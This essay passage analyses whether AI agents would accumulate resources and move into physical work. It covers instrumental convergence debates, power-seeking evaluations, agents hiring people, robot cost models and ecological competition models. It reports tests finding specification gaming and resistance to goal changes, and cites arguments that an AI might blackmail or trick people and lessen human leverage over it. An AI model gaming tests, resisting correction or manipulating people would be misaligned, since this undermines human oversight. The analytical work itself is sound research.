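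Thorstad finds the first two theorems in the Benson-Tilsen and Soares model plausible but unsurprising, since an agent with no concern for people would be expected to treat them badly. The third theorem, on limited concern, depends on how much the agent cares about the region where people live, which its designers presumably decide. If they made it care about this region more than any other, it would bring resources in instead of taking them out. They could also cap its goals or make it averse to risk. Thorstad also suggests multiplying the value of each act by γ, the probability that people would judge the act not to be catastrophic, so an act worth 1,000 with a γ of 0.01 would count for only 10.

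These remedies depend on designers getting the details right. In the Bit Universe, an agent that cared deeply about the meadow would still destroy the pattern people liked if it valued the number of 1s and they didn't. Thorstad replies that Benson-Tilsen and Soares assert, rather than show, that human preferences are too complicated for a machine to share. His objection is fair, since the theorems don't address that claim.

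Thorstad mainly argues against the prediction of catastrophe, but the claim that AIs without bodies would stay digital can be false even if no catastrophe occurs. Thorstad describes hoping to receive a monthly salary as an ordinary case of pursuing a useful resource. If AI agents pursued resources in this way, by saving money and buying land for solar panels at the market price, they would no longer be competing only for digital resources, even if they obeyed every law and cared a great deal about people.

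### Goals that run out

An agent with a short task has much less reason to accumulate anything. Gallow imagines an AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Collecting resources would make the person wait longer.

An agent with a small goal may still accumulate resources. Bostrom has pointed out that an agent with the goal of making 32 paperclips could finish them and then keep using resources to check that there were 32, since each check would make it slightly more certain. But this assumes that checking uses up nothing the agent cares about. If the agent starts out 99% sure, each check halves its remaining doubt, and it considers doing a check as bad as losing a hundredth of a percentage point of certainty, it would stop after six checks.

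Another approach is to build agents that accept any good-enough plan instead of looking for the best one. Benson-Tilsen and Soares trace this idea to the economist Herbert Simon, who suggested it in 1956. They aren't sure it would be safe, because a good-enough plan might be to build a second, powerful agent that does look for the best one.

People may also want agents with open-ended goals. The goal in the Bottleneck Labs trial, to make as much money as possible, had no upper limit, but the trial lasted only three days, too short for the models to profit from a power station. A company that gave an agent the same goal for 20 years would give it enough time.

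### What current models do

Tests have found little sign that current models seek resources beyond their tasks. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) put seven leading models in charge of an isolated Linux computer and gave them routine jobs, such as finding and stopping the program that was using the most processing power. The researchers checked whether the models acquired resources, avoided oversight or resisted shutdown beyond what the job required. Hoarding resources, collecting unnecessary data and diverting processing time from other programs would all have counted.

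Azarm and colleagues ran 2,800 tasks in four conditions, some of which included a warning that the model would face termination if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. The AI models used to judge the results tended to flag harmless extra steps as power-seeking, so the researchers corrected the figures using human ratings. The corrected rate for all kinds of power-seeking together was between zero and about 5%, depending on the model. The judges caught every case when the researchers explicitly prompted models to seek power, so missed cases don't explain the low rates. Specification gaming, which means satisfying the wording or tests of a task without doing what it was for, and resistance to goal changes were bigger problems.

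These results are reassuring about short jobs. A model had at most 25 turns for each job and ten jobs in a run, and nothing it gathered would have been useful afterwards, so even a perfect maximiser might not have collected spare processing time. Current models may have no tendency to accumulate resources, or they may have one that appears only when there is enough time to benefit from it. The low rates are equally consistent with both explanations.

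In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) measured how much an agent's actions influence what happens next. In text games and in tasks involving websites and software tools, agents with more influence also tended to perform better. This supports the claim that influence is useful, which is the part of the convergence thesis that Gallow and Thorstad find easiest to accept, but it isn't evidence that the agents were trying to gain more influence.

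The agents on iLands try to get money, and they have no fixed end date. But they have to earn tokens to keep running, so we can't tell from their behaviour whether an agent that already had enough to keep running would go on accumulating. Even if most agents wouldn't, a population could come to hold more and more resources if the few that saved the most were the ones that lasted.

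## Owning robots, renting them or paying people

An agent that manages a farm could control weeds by paying people to pull them, renting a weeding machine, instructing machines that the farm's owner already has, or buying a robot. Only a robot it bought would be likely to become its body, so whether digital agents acquire bodies depends partly on how these options compare.

Firms face the same choice when they decide whether to make a part or buy it. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist at all, when they could buy every service on the market. His answer was that using a market has costs of its own, such as finding a supplier, agreeing on terms and checking the result. A firm does the work itself when those costs and the supplier's price add up to more than the cost of doing it in-house. An agent would have to consider a few other things as well:

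| | Paying people | Renting a machine | Directing someone else's machines | Owning a robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | A wage for the hours worked | A rental fee, but no purchase | Often little extra | A large purchase, then a low hourly cost |
| Reliability | People can correct bad instructions | The rental company does repairs | Depends on the owner | The agent has to arrange repairs |
| Delay | Hours or days to find someone | Delivery and set-up | None if the machine is free | Weeks or months at first, then none |
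| Legal standing | Someone must be the employer or client | Someone must sign the contract | The owner already has it | Someone must hold the title |
| Refusal | A worker can say no or quit | The company can end the rental | The owner can take back control | The legal owner can switch it off |

An AI system generally can't legally own property or sign a contract in its own name, so an agent can "own" a robot only in the sense that a person or company holds it for the agent's use.

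### Agents that pay people

In February 2026 a website called RentAHuman opened to let AI agents hire people. By December, its page *Hire humans for any task* advertised more than 787,000 profiles. Tasks are much scarcer than profiles. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 tasks publicly visible on February 20. The median pay was $25, and the median task had 29 applications. Only 37 tasks were marked "completed", and the site showed no worker places filled for 35 of those.

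It is also hard to tell how many of the employers are AIs. About a third of the tasks came through channels meant for software, but people can use them too. The site labelled nearly every employer as human, including all those who used these channels.

*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 tasks from the end of May, almost all on RentAHuman. Just under half required someone to act in the physical world. Only 72 had a label naming an agent or bot as the requester, and those came from 20 displayed names.

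An agent that pays for weeding can't go and look at the field, so it has to check the work from a distance. Of the 779 tasks in the listings, 37% required a photo as proof and 31% required workers to prove their identity. Providing this proof takes workers' time and reduces their privacy, and a photo of one tidy row is little evidence of the state of the rest of the field.

The startup Andon Labs has tried longer-term employment. It signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave an AI agent called Luna control of it. Luna posted job listings and interviewed people by phone, according to blooloop's *Andon Market*. It hired two full-time workers, but Andon Labs legally employs them and guarantees their pay (Fortune, 2026). *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna later dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, after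 being reminded of a policy that Luna had written and forgotten. By September the shop was losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

Andon Labs also has an AI manager, Mona, at a café in Stockholm. Willison (2026) recounts in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove. When the staff pointed this out, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. A robot that only followed orders might have tried to cook them that way. People on site can make up for a good deal of bad management, and their hourly wage doesn't reflect this advantage.

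*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a paper on criminal law, points out that an agent that hires people gains the use of everything they can do, such as driving or moving objects. It warns that hiring also spreads responsibility among the person who instructed the agent, the agent itself and the worker. A worker who sees only one small task may not realize there is any reason to refuse it.

Yudkowsky and Soares, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that an AI could also get help by blackmailing people, tricking them or just asking. They compare such an AI to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. When OpenAI turned off its GPT-4o model, the number of users demanding it back surprised some of the company's researchers. Another language model drew hundreds of people to a Halloween parade that didn't exist. These cases show that an AI's words can get people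 to act, but neither model was carrying out a plan, and drawing a crowd for an evening is much easier than keeping a mine staffed for years. Crime bosses in prison also tend to rely on organisations they built before they were caught.

### What robots can do in 2026

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026), an industry body, counts 5 million industrial robots in use, including more than 600,000 installed in 2025. Most are arms that do one job in one place. Manufacturers worldwide have only 152 robots for every 10,000 workers, or about one for every 66. South Korea has the highest ratio, with about one for every nine.

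A humanoid robot could in principle do many jobs in places built for people. LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), which reprints an IFR press release, reports sales of about 7,000 full-size humanoids in 2025. Most current uses are specialised, and many need a person to steer the robot remotely. The IFR says the business case is still weak, particularly in industry. Most buyers wanted the robots to help develop AI models, according to CNA's *Around 7,000 humanoid robots sold in 2025* (2026).

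Sales have since grown quickly, though estimates vary. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, reports IDC's count of nearly 25,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives two lower counts, 19,100 and just over 22,000, and a Chinese industry group's claim of more than 30,000 from China alone. Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, cite another Chinese report that puts China's total above 40,000. The counts may differ partly because they include different sizes of robot. Even the highest count is much smaller than the number of industrial arms.

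Language models can control robots in two main ways. A model can choose from a list of skills, such as "pick up the cup", and leave the movements to other software. Or engineers can train a model to turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements, as Google DeepMind did with RT-2 in 2023. Large models are usually too slow to keep a walking robot balanced, so a small, fast controller does that.

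Yudkowsky and Soares think that software now limits robots more than hardware does. If so, an update could make robots people have already bought much more useful, and the longer capable software takes to arrive, the more robots there will be for it to control. The IFR's list of obstacles only partly supports their view, because it includes programming but also maintenance costs, safety standards and reliable handling of objects, which depends on hands as well as software.

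### How much work a robot needs to pay for itself

An agent should own a robot rather than pay people if it has more than H hours of work for the robot each year, where

H = F / (s × w − c)

Here F is the robot's yearly fixed cost, w is the hourly cost of a person, s is the robot's speed compared with a person's, and c is the robot's hourly running cost.

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) puts the price of a humanoid robot at $30,000 to $150,000 and the pay of American labourers at $13 to $26 an hour. Robot prices have fallen sharply since, according to China Daily's *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (2026), so the example below uses one robot at $100,000 and another at $30,000. Suppose each lasts five years and needs 15% of its price in upkeep every year. The $100,000 robot then has fixed costs of $35,000 a year. Suppose also that electricity and computing cost $1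 an hour, and that a person costs $25 an hour, with $20 for wages and $5 for taxes, fees and checking.

Industrial arms are cheaper. The International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) values the world's industrial robot installations at $16.7 billion, or about $31,000 per robot if that covers the 542,000 that factories installed in 2024. If the gripper, safety fence and programming together cost twice as much as the robot, the total is $93,000. Spread over ten years, with annual upkeep at 5% of the total, that comes to about $14,000 a year.

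| Hours of robot work per year at which owning beats paying people | As fast as a person | Half as fast | A quarter as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 humanoid | 1,460 | 3,040 | 6,670 |
| $30,000 humanoid | 440 | 910 | 2,000 |
| Industrial arm, installed | 580 | 1,220 | 2,670 |

A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year. A robot might run for 6,000 after charging and repairs, so the expensive humanoid would never pay for itself at a quarter of human speed. It would also rarely pay for itself if somebody had to steer it all the time, because its owner would be paying for both a robot and a person. The exceptions are places where people can't safely go, or where remote operators earn much less than workers on site.

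Renting suits an agent with less work. If a company rented out the $100,000 humanoid for $15 an hour and found customers for 4,000 hours a year, its fixed cost would be $8.75 an hour, so it would make a profit. At that price, an agent would do better to rent a robot as fast as a person for up to about 2,330 hours a year, and to own one beyond that. If the robot worked at half speed, it would need two hours to do what a person does in one. Renting it for those two hours would cost $32, including the running cost of $1 an hour, so the agent would pay people until it had enough work to justify buying. According to LiveNews.co.nz, renting is already the main business model in the United States for robots that move goods.

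If the farm needs 200 hours of weeding a year, people would cost $5,000, a rented robot as fast as a person $3,200, and the agent's own robot $35,200. An agent that managed 20 such farms would need 4,000 hours, and owning a robot would be cheapest at $39,000, compared with $64,000 for renting and $100,000 for people. But weeds tend to grow on all the farms at the same time, and one robot can't weed 20 farms at once.

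Rapid progress in AI makes owning a robot riskier. *The Internet of Physical AI Agents* (Morabito and Tatipamula, 2026) notes that AI models change within weeks, while robots and vehicles stay in service for years. Owners have to pay for upgrades and new safety certification, or replace the hardware early. If the $100,000 humanoid became obsolete after two years, it would have to work about 2,700 hours a year, instead of 1,460, to cost less than a person who works at the same speed.

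On these figures, owning robots makes more sense for companies that can keep them busy than for individual agents. An agent would have a stronger reason to own one if it expected people to refuse the work, or if a delay of a few hours would be very expensive.

### Machines that maintain their own hardware

Weeding is simple compared with keeping a data centre running. At the costs and lifetimes given earlier, a gigawatt of capacity, enough for a million of the one-kilowatt agents, needs about $5.6 billion of replacement equipment and construction a year. For AIs to provide this without people, their machines would have to:

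1. mine copper, iron ore, quartz and many other minerals, and refine them, in some cases to extreme purity;
2. build and repair power stations, transformers and transmission lines;
3. make chips, as well as the specialised machines that chip factories use;
4. transport the parts, install them and replace those that fail;
5. build and repair the robots that do all this work, including their motors, bearings and chips.

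Robots could multiply without any single robot being able to copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar think it more plausible that a large set of factories would reproduce collectively, with some making parts for machines that make parts for other machines. But together the factories would have to make every part they need. If they could make everything except bearings, they would have to buy bearings from people or gradually stop working.

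An AI population's independence, θ, is one measure of how close it is to this point. θ is the fraction of its productivity that the population would keep without human labour, institutions and infrastructure, and it depends on how long people are gone. If everyone stopped work today, batteries and diesel generators would keep many data centres running for hours or days, so θ would start high, then fall to almost nothing as the fuel ran out and the grid failed. Even with unlimited electricity, about a fifth of the servers would wear out each year, with nobody to make new ones.

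### The industrial explosion

Davidson and Hadshar expect AI and robotics eventually to close this loop, with robot factories building more and better robot factories, which do the same. They call this an industrial explosion. They think it would begin after AI has automated most thinking work, because physical tasks are more varied and there is less data on how people do them. It would be slower at first, because robots take much longer to make than copies of software.

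In the first stage, AIs direct human workers, who might wear cameras and microphones and receive constant advice. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could double output by making individual workers more productive, triple it through better-run organisations, and double it again as office workers move to manual jobs. Together, these gains would multiply output by 12, which they round to about 10.

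That seems optimistic. The figure for organisations comes from the gap between top firms and average ones, and some of that gap may reflect better equipment, which advice can't supply. Former office workers would need tools and somewhere to use them. Many people would also dislike taking orders through a phone all day, and Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that the gains might mean less freedom.

In the second stage, robots replace the workers. Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways how long the number of robots would take to double. The first uses figures for American manufacturers, which produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital (they write billions, evidently by mistake). At that rate, factories could produce new equipment worth as much as their existing capital in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.

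Their second method compares the price of a robot with what it could earn. A labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night and was twice as productive per hour would do $240,000 of work a year, enough to pay back its $100,000 price in five months. But fast growth would require new factories, which take a year or two to build. After allowing for this and for cheaper AI labour, their estimate is again about a year.

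The main text's final estimate is a doubling time of roughly a year, while the appendix's is "a few years". Either would be much faster than today's growth. The number of industrial robots grew by 9% in 2025, and at that pace it doubles every eight years.

The first estimate is sensitive to what it leaves out. If factories put all their output into new equipment and none of it wore out, the stock would grow by 48% a year and double in under two years. If half the output paid for labour and 8% of the equipment wore out each year, doubling would take more than four years. Davidson and Hadshar consider labour costs, but expect the gains from running factories around the clock to outweigh them. Manufacturing also depends on mines and power stations, which usually need more capital per dollar of output than factories do.

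Damon Binder, a researcher with a doctorate in physics, has made an estimate that includes such suppliers, using input–output tables, which record how much each industry buys from the others. In Forethought's interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), he puts the doubling time at roughly a year if labour were free, even with heavy regulation. Including suppliers makes the figure more credible, but the estimate assumes robots can do every job. The person who reposted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

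Growth could speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles. In the last stage, very small machines would build things atom by atom, and the robot population might double in days or weeks. As evidence, they cite fruit fly populations, which can double in days, and rat populations, which can double in about six weeks. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill revisit the case for weekly doubling and the limits that natural resources might set.

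This last stage is the most speculative. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion humanoids, or about 12,000 for every person. They then extend past trends in manufacturing costs until the robots reach that number. Depending on the trend they choose, the final doubling time is a few days, a few hours or less than a second. No factory could double in less than a second, so the trends must break down at some point, but the calculation can't show where. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note and warn that other equipment might improve more slowly than robots and limit overall growth.

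### Physical industry without bodies

Even an industrial explosion wouldn't require any agent to have a body. One agent could schedule the trucks at a copper mine, another could order spare parts for a power station, and a third could plan production at a chip factory. Simple controllers or human crews would operate the machines, and the agents would move between sites as needed. No agent would continuously control any particular machine, so none would have a body. But if the mine and the factories closed for good, all three agents would eventually stop running.

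The first two premises of the staying-digital claim could therefore be true of every agent even if the population as a whole depended on ore and electricity. Similarly, a city depends on farms even though few of its residents are farmers.

The agents don't have to plan any of this, since part of what they pay for chips eventually reaches a mine. For now, people do most of the work along the way and could refuse to do it, which gives them some bargaining power over any AI that depends on them. People would lose much of that power if robots took over those jobs, even if ordinary companies owned the robots and no agent had asked for one.

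## Models of competition from ecology, applied to AI populations

Whether an agent benefits more from renting extra chips or a robot depends partly on how many other agents sell the same digital work. Ecologists study this kind of crowding with the Lotka-Volterra competition equations, which date from the 1920s and 1930s. The equations show when two populations can live on the same resources and when one will eliminate the other. AI systems may not reproduce in the way the equations require, but Hintze warns that models that copied themselves and evolved would compete for resources as species do.

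### From one population to two

The simplest case is a single population with N members. If resources are plentiful, each member adds new members at an average rate r, so the population grows by rN per unit of time and never stops growing. According to Dynamics of Living Systems' *Interacting Species*, a chapter of a course in theoretical biology, Pierre-François Verhulst introduced a more realistic equation in 1838. In this equation, each new member lowers everyone's growth rate by the same amount, until growth stops at the carrying capacity K:

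dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Suppose K is 1,000 agents and r is 10% a day. A population of 100 grows by 9 agents a day and a population of 500 by 25. A population of 900 grows by only 9 a day, because it is already close to K.

Now add a second population that uses some of the same resources. The competition coefficient α₁₂ converts its members into equivalent members of the first. If α₁₂ is 0.5, two members of the second population slow the first population's growth as much as one extra member of the first would. The first population therefore grows as if it had N₁ + α₁₂N₂ members, and the second as if it had N₂ + α₂₁N₁:

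dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(1 − (N₁ + α₁₂N₂)/K₁)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂(1 − (N₂ + α₂₁N₁)/K₂)

To see which populations survive, imagine that the second is alone and has reached K₂ when a few members of the first arrive. N₁ is close to zero, so the newcomers increase only if K₁ > α₁₂K₂. In the same way, a few members of the second population can increase among an established first population only if K₂ > α₂₁K₁. Each condition can hold or fail, which gives four outcomes:

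| | K₂ > α₂₁K₁ | K₂ < α₂₁K₁ |
|---|---|---|
| **K₁ > α₁₂K₂** | Both survive | The first eliminates the second |
| **K₁ < α₁₂K₂** | The second eliminates the first | Either can win, depending on the starting numbers |

Multiplying the two conditions for coexistence shows that α₁₂ × α₂₁ must be less than 1. Roughly, each population has to limit its own growth more than it limits the other's.

Neither population's growth rate appears in these conditions. Agents that copy themselves every 15 minutes will reach the final balance sooner than agents that take a month, but in three of the four cases this doesn't make them more likely to survive. In the fourth case, speed can decide the winner, because either population can keep the other out once it has a large enough lead.

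### Two kinds of agent sharing chips

Suppose one kind of agent writes software, another edits video, and the two share some of their chips. The chips could support 1,000 software agents or 800 video agents. Let α₁₂ be 0.5 and α₂₁ be 0.6. Both conditions for coexistence hold, because 1,000 is more than 0.5 × 800 = 400, and 800 is more than 0.6 × 1,000 = 600. The populations stop changing when

N₁ + 0.5N₂ = 1,000

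N₂ + 0.6N₁ = 800

The solution is roughly 857 software agents and 286 video agents. Their total, 1,143, is more than either kind could reach alone, because each uses some capacity that the other leaves free.

If the software agents start using more of the chips that the video agents depend on, α₂₁ rises. At 0.79, there are about 992 software agents and only 17 video agents. At 0.8 or above, the video agents disappear and the software agents increase to 1,000.

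If α₁₂ also rose, to 1.5, either kind could eliminate the other, depending on their starting numbers. For example, 900 software agents would eliminate 50 video agents, but 700 video agents would eliminate 100 software agents. When two kinds of agent need similar hardware, coefficients this high suggest that they are interfering with each other directly.

### What the symbols mean for AI systems

| Symbol | Meaning for AI agents | How to measure it | Main difficulty |
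|---|---|---|---|
| N | Agents of one kind running at the same time | Count them in the records of platforms and cloud companies | Some agents use far more compute than others |
| r | Growth rate when chips and customers are plentiful | Follow a new kind of agent through its first weeks | People may be creating the agents |
| K | The most agents that the chips and customers could support | Divide the hardware by what each agent needs, divide total income by what each agent costs, and take the smaller number | Prices and hardware change from month to month |
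| α | The effect of one agent of another kind, compared with one of the same kind | Add agents of one kind to some markets but not others | The effect may depend on which other agents are present |

The iLands agents show that r can be hard to interpret. If the platform's September and October counts are comparable, the population doubled about every five weeks, so r was about 0.15 a week. But people create these agents, so this figure may mostly reflect how fast people signed up.

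A population's carrying capacity, K, can also depend on other populations. *Models of Ecological Fitting* (2026) points out that trees compete for the same space and light, so an ecologist might give them a shared carrying capacity, while the carrying capacity for birds depends on the number of trees. Agents that rent the same chips are like the trees. An agent that checks other agents' code is more like a bird, because it has more work when there are more coding agents, even if it also competes with them for chips.

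The hardest quantity to measure is α. One could estimate it from how much two kinds of agent overlap in what they can do, but overlap may be a poor guide. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) finds that AI developers' capabilities have converged while usage has spread out among them. Models with similar abilities can evidently keep separate customers, at least for a while. Ecologists have had the same difficulty. Tilman (1980), in *Resources*, notes that there was no strong theoretical basis for estimating α from overlap, and that the biologist Georgii Gause had to rely on intuition to estimate how two yeasts would affect each other.

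An experiment would be more reliable, and easier to run with agents than with birds. A platform could double the number of video agents in a randomly chosen half of its markets and see how many software agents dropped out. Even then, the result might apply only to the mix of agents in the experiment. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) suggests that one type of agent might collaborate best with its own type, while another might do well by exploiting the first. α would then change with the population, and the equations, which treat it as constant, would be only a rough guide.

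### Competitive exclusion

If two kinds of agent use the same resources in the same way, an extra agent of either kind has the same effect on both, so both coefficients are 1. The conditions for coexistence become K₁ > K₂ and K₂ > K₁, which can't both be true. The kind with the higher carrying capacity therefore eliminates the other, a result called competitive exclusion.

Ecologists often call the competitive exclusion principle Gause's principle, because Gause tested it on single-celled *Paramecium* in 1934. Hardin (1960), in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, objects that Gause never stated it clearly, and that the naturalist Joseph Grinnell had done so by 1904. Hardin's own version is "Complete competitors cannot coexist", though he admits that all four words are ambiguous. He means that if two populations live in the same place, do the same thing and don't interbreed, the one that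 multiplies even slightly faster will eventually replace the other. Hardin adds that no two growth rates are ever exactly equal, so one population will always replace the other.

To illustrate this, Hardin imagines a bank with two depositors, one earning 2% interest and the other 2.01%. Whenever their combined savings reach $2 million, the bank takes half, in proportion to what each depositor has. The depositor with the higher rate ends up with all the money.

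If the depositors start with equal savings and the bank pays interest once a year, the second depositor needs about 70,000 years to become a thousand times richer than the first. If the bank paid interest every 15 minutes, about the time it takes to copy a large model, the second depositor would need two years. A tiny advantage could therefore matter much sooner among agents than among elephants, if agents did replace one another that fast.

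Hardin's condition that the competing populations don't interbreed may not hold for software. If some agents win because they have a better planning method, their rivals may be able to copy it. Competition would then eliminate the old method, but most of the agents could survive by adopting the new one.

Observation alone can't refute the principle, as Hardin acknowledges. When two similar species coexist, a believer can always look for a hidden difference between them. Hardin defends this by comparing the principle to Newton's first law, which scientists also can't test in isolation. In *Competitive Exclusion* (1960), the ecologist Lamont Cole replied that the principle was a "trite maxim" that might lead people to neglect important evidence. His warning applies to AI agents too, because any two kinds will differ in some way. A useful prediction must state in advance which resources limit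 each kind.

### Who can survive on the least?

The Lotka–Volterra equations don't explain why one population has an advantage over another. Suppose two populations of agents share 1,000 chips, every agent needs one chip, and nothing else limits the agents. Then the carrying capacities, K₁ and K₂, are both 1,000, the competition coefficients are both 1, and any mix of the two populations that fills all the chips can last indefinitely. The equations don't determine which population gets a chip when one becomes free.

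Tilman calls the equations "more descriptive than predictive" for this reason, and tracks the amount of the resource instead. A population grows as long as there is more of the resource than it needs to replace its losses, and it uses more as it grows. The population that can survive on the least keeps growing after the others have stopped. It eventually reduces the supply below what they need, and they die out.

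For agents that sell their work, the resource could be paid tasks. An agent that costs c dollars an hour to run and earns p dollars a task breaks even at

R* = c/p tasks an hour

where R* is ecologists' symbol for the least a population can survive on. If an agent costs $2 an hour and earns $5 a task, it breaks even at 0.4 tasks an hour. An agent that costs $3 an hour needs 0.6. Suppose customers post 600 tasks an hour, the agents share them evenly, and owners add agents when they make money and remove them when they lose it.

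| Agents in the market | Tasks per agent per hour | Hourly profit at a cost of $2 | Hourly profit at a cost of $3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1.0 | $3.00 | $2.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | $1.00 | $0 |
| 1,200 | 0.5 | $0.50 | −$0.50 |
| 1,500 | 0.4 | $0 | −$1.00 |

If only the $3 agents existed, there would be 1,000 of them. But a $2 agent could still make a profit of a dollar an hour, so $2 agents enter. Each new agent leaves less work for the others, so the $3 agents lose money and leave. In the end there are 1,500 of the $2 agents and none of the $3 agents. The Lotka–Volterra equations give the same result, with carrying capacities of 1,500 and 1,000 and both competition coefficients equal to 1.

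The losing agents may seem secure for some time. *Competition for resources* describes a similar pattern in a model with two consumers and one resource. If there is enough of the resource, the weaker consumer can maintain its population until the stronger one becomes numerous.

Replacing expensive agents with cheaper ones doesn't reduce the total cost if customers keep paying $5 a task and anyone can add agents. Running 1,000 agents at $3 an hour each costs $3,000 an hour, and so does running 1,500 at $2. Both populations complete the same 600 tasks an hour, which bring in $3,000. Lower costs per agent lead to more agents, and all the income is still spent on running them.

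The agents might also compete on price. Hardin cites the mathematician Joseph Bertrand, who pointed out in 1883 that if two merchants sell identical goods, the one who charges slightly less gets all the business. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) found that the language model with the largest share of a simulated job market had underbid aggressively. Its share was only about 15%, but each model could take at most three of the 16 jobs in a round, so none could have taken over the market.

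A more expensive agent can still win if it earns more per task. If the $3 agent's work is good enough to earn $8 a task, it breaks even at 0.375 tasks an hour and eliminates the $2 agent. A subsidy has the same effect. If an owner pays half the $3 agent's costs, it breaks even at 0.3 tasks an hour at the original price. iLands pays part of its agents' running costs, so they could eliminate unsubsidized agents that are cheaper to run.

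### When agents pay nothing while idle

Exclusion depends on agents having costs while they wait for work. *The Principle of Competitive Survival* (Garvey and Fowler, 2024) presents a model of competition in which every population survives, however many populations and resources there are. Each population's carrying capacity depends on how much of the resources is left. With a single resource, the populations eventually share it in proportion to how well they can use it, so a population that uses it half as well as another ends up half as large.

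The reason is that a small population in their model has no break-even point and can grow as long as any of its resources remain. That is unrealistic for an animal, which uses energy even when it finds no food, and for an agent that rents a chip by the hour. But it is reasonable for an agent that pays only for the compute it uses and stays on a drive until a customer arrives. If a task costs such an agent $4 and brings in $5, the agent could survive on one task a year, as long as it could also cover a small storage cost and no rival pushed the price below $4.

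The way cloud companies charge could therefore affect how many kinds of agent survive. Agents with too little work would soon disappear if they had to pay by the hour, but a market could support thousands of rarely used specialists if they paid only for each task.

Garvey and Fowler conclude that the classical equations describe "antagonism, aggression and warfare" instead of competition for resources. This conclusion is too strong, because the $2 agents eliminated the $3 agents just by taking some of their work. The disagreement is mostly about whether competitors can survive on arbitrarily few resources, which some agents can do and others can't.

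### What allows competitors to coexist

Competitors can coexist even if they use all the same resources, provided they need them in different proportions. Suppose each coding agent needs three units of memory and one of processing, while each video agent needs one unit of memory and three of processing. With 400 units of each resource, coding agents alone would run out of memory at 133 agents, and video agents alone would run out of processing at the same number. Together, 100 agents of each type would use all the memory and processing.

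In this example, α can be calculated from the agents' resource use. Memory limits the coding agents, and a video agent uses a third as much memory as a coding agent, so α₁₂ is 1/3. Processing limits the video agents, and a coding agent uses a third as much processing as a video agent, so α₂₁ is also 1/3. Tilman's general condition for stable coexistence is that each population must use relatively more of the resource that limits its own growth. If each used relatively more of the resource that limits the other, whichever population was established first would win.

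Increasing the supply of a resource can therefore reduce variety. Suppose memory became so plentiful that it no longer limited either kind of agent. Coding agents and video agents would then compete for processing. If both earned the same amount per hour, coding agents could pay three times as much for each unit of processing, because they need only a third as much. They would eliminate the video agents, which had survived partly because the memory shortage held the coding agents back.

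The number of resources doesn't set a strict limit on the number of competitors. *Coexistence of Species Competing for Shared Resources* (Armstrong and McGehee, 1976) describes a model in which any number of species can coexist on four resources. Earlier proofs that each species needs its own resource had made a restrictive assumption about how growth rates depend on resources. Tilman also found that an unlimited number of species could coexist if the ratio of resources differed from place to place. One data centre might have plenty of memory and another plenty of processing power, so each could suit a different mixture of agents.

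Changing conditions can also prevent exclusion. Hutchinson (1961), in *The Paradox of the Plankton*, asked why so many species of phytoplankton, the tiny algae that drift in lakes and seas, can live in a small volume of well-mixed water. They need similar nutrients, which are very scarce in summer, so one species should have eliminated the rest. Hutchinson's main answer was that conditions change before any species has time to win. The outcome depends on how the time needed for exclusion compares with the time between important changes:

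- If exclusion is much faster, as with fast-breeding bacteria in steady conditions, one species wins before anything changes.
- If the two times are similar, as with many plankton, the competition may never reach a final balance.
- If exclusion is much slower, as with birds and mammals, species have to cope with the full range of conditions while they compete, and one may still win.

AI agents could easily be in the second group, since a new iLands agent can run out of tokens within weeks and AI models change about as quickly. A price cut or a software update might make a nearly bankrupt agent competitive again. But change doesn't guarantee coexistence. *Competitive Exclusion in an Artificial Foraging Ecosystem* (Stevenson, 2022) adds seasons to a simulation of two competing species, and the species coexist only within narrow ranges of conditions.

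Hutchinson recognised that constant change could also cause species to die out by chance. Yet fossils in one pond showed that some of the same algae had lived together for centuries, possibly because some plankton survive on the lake bed in bad times and later return to open water. AI agents could persist in a similar way, since an agent that lost nearly all its customers could lie dormant until someone restarted it when conditions improved.

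Populations can also help one another. Hutchinson notes that some algae need vitamins that others release, so an efficient species may depend on a less efficient one. Similarly, an efficient agent that relies on a less efficient agent's research would harm itself by eliminating that agent. Predators can protect weaker competitors by holding back the stronger ones. A spam filter that learned to block the most common kind of message might have the same effect, leaving more room for agents that send unusual messages.

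### Why crowding could reward physical work

Hardin observes that businesses escape competition by selling something slightly different, and compares this to species occupying different niches. AI agents could do the same when profits fall in a crowded digital market, and some of the work they turn to will be physical.

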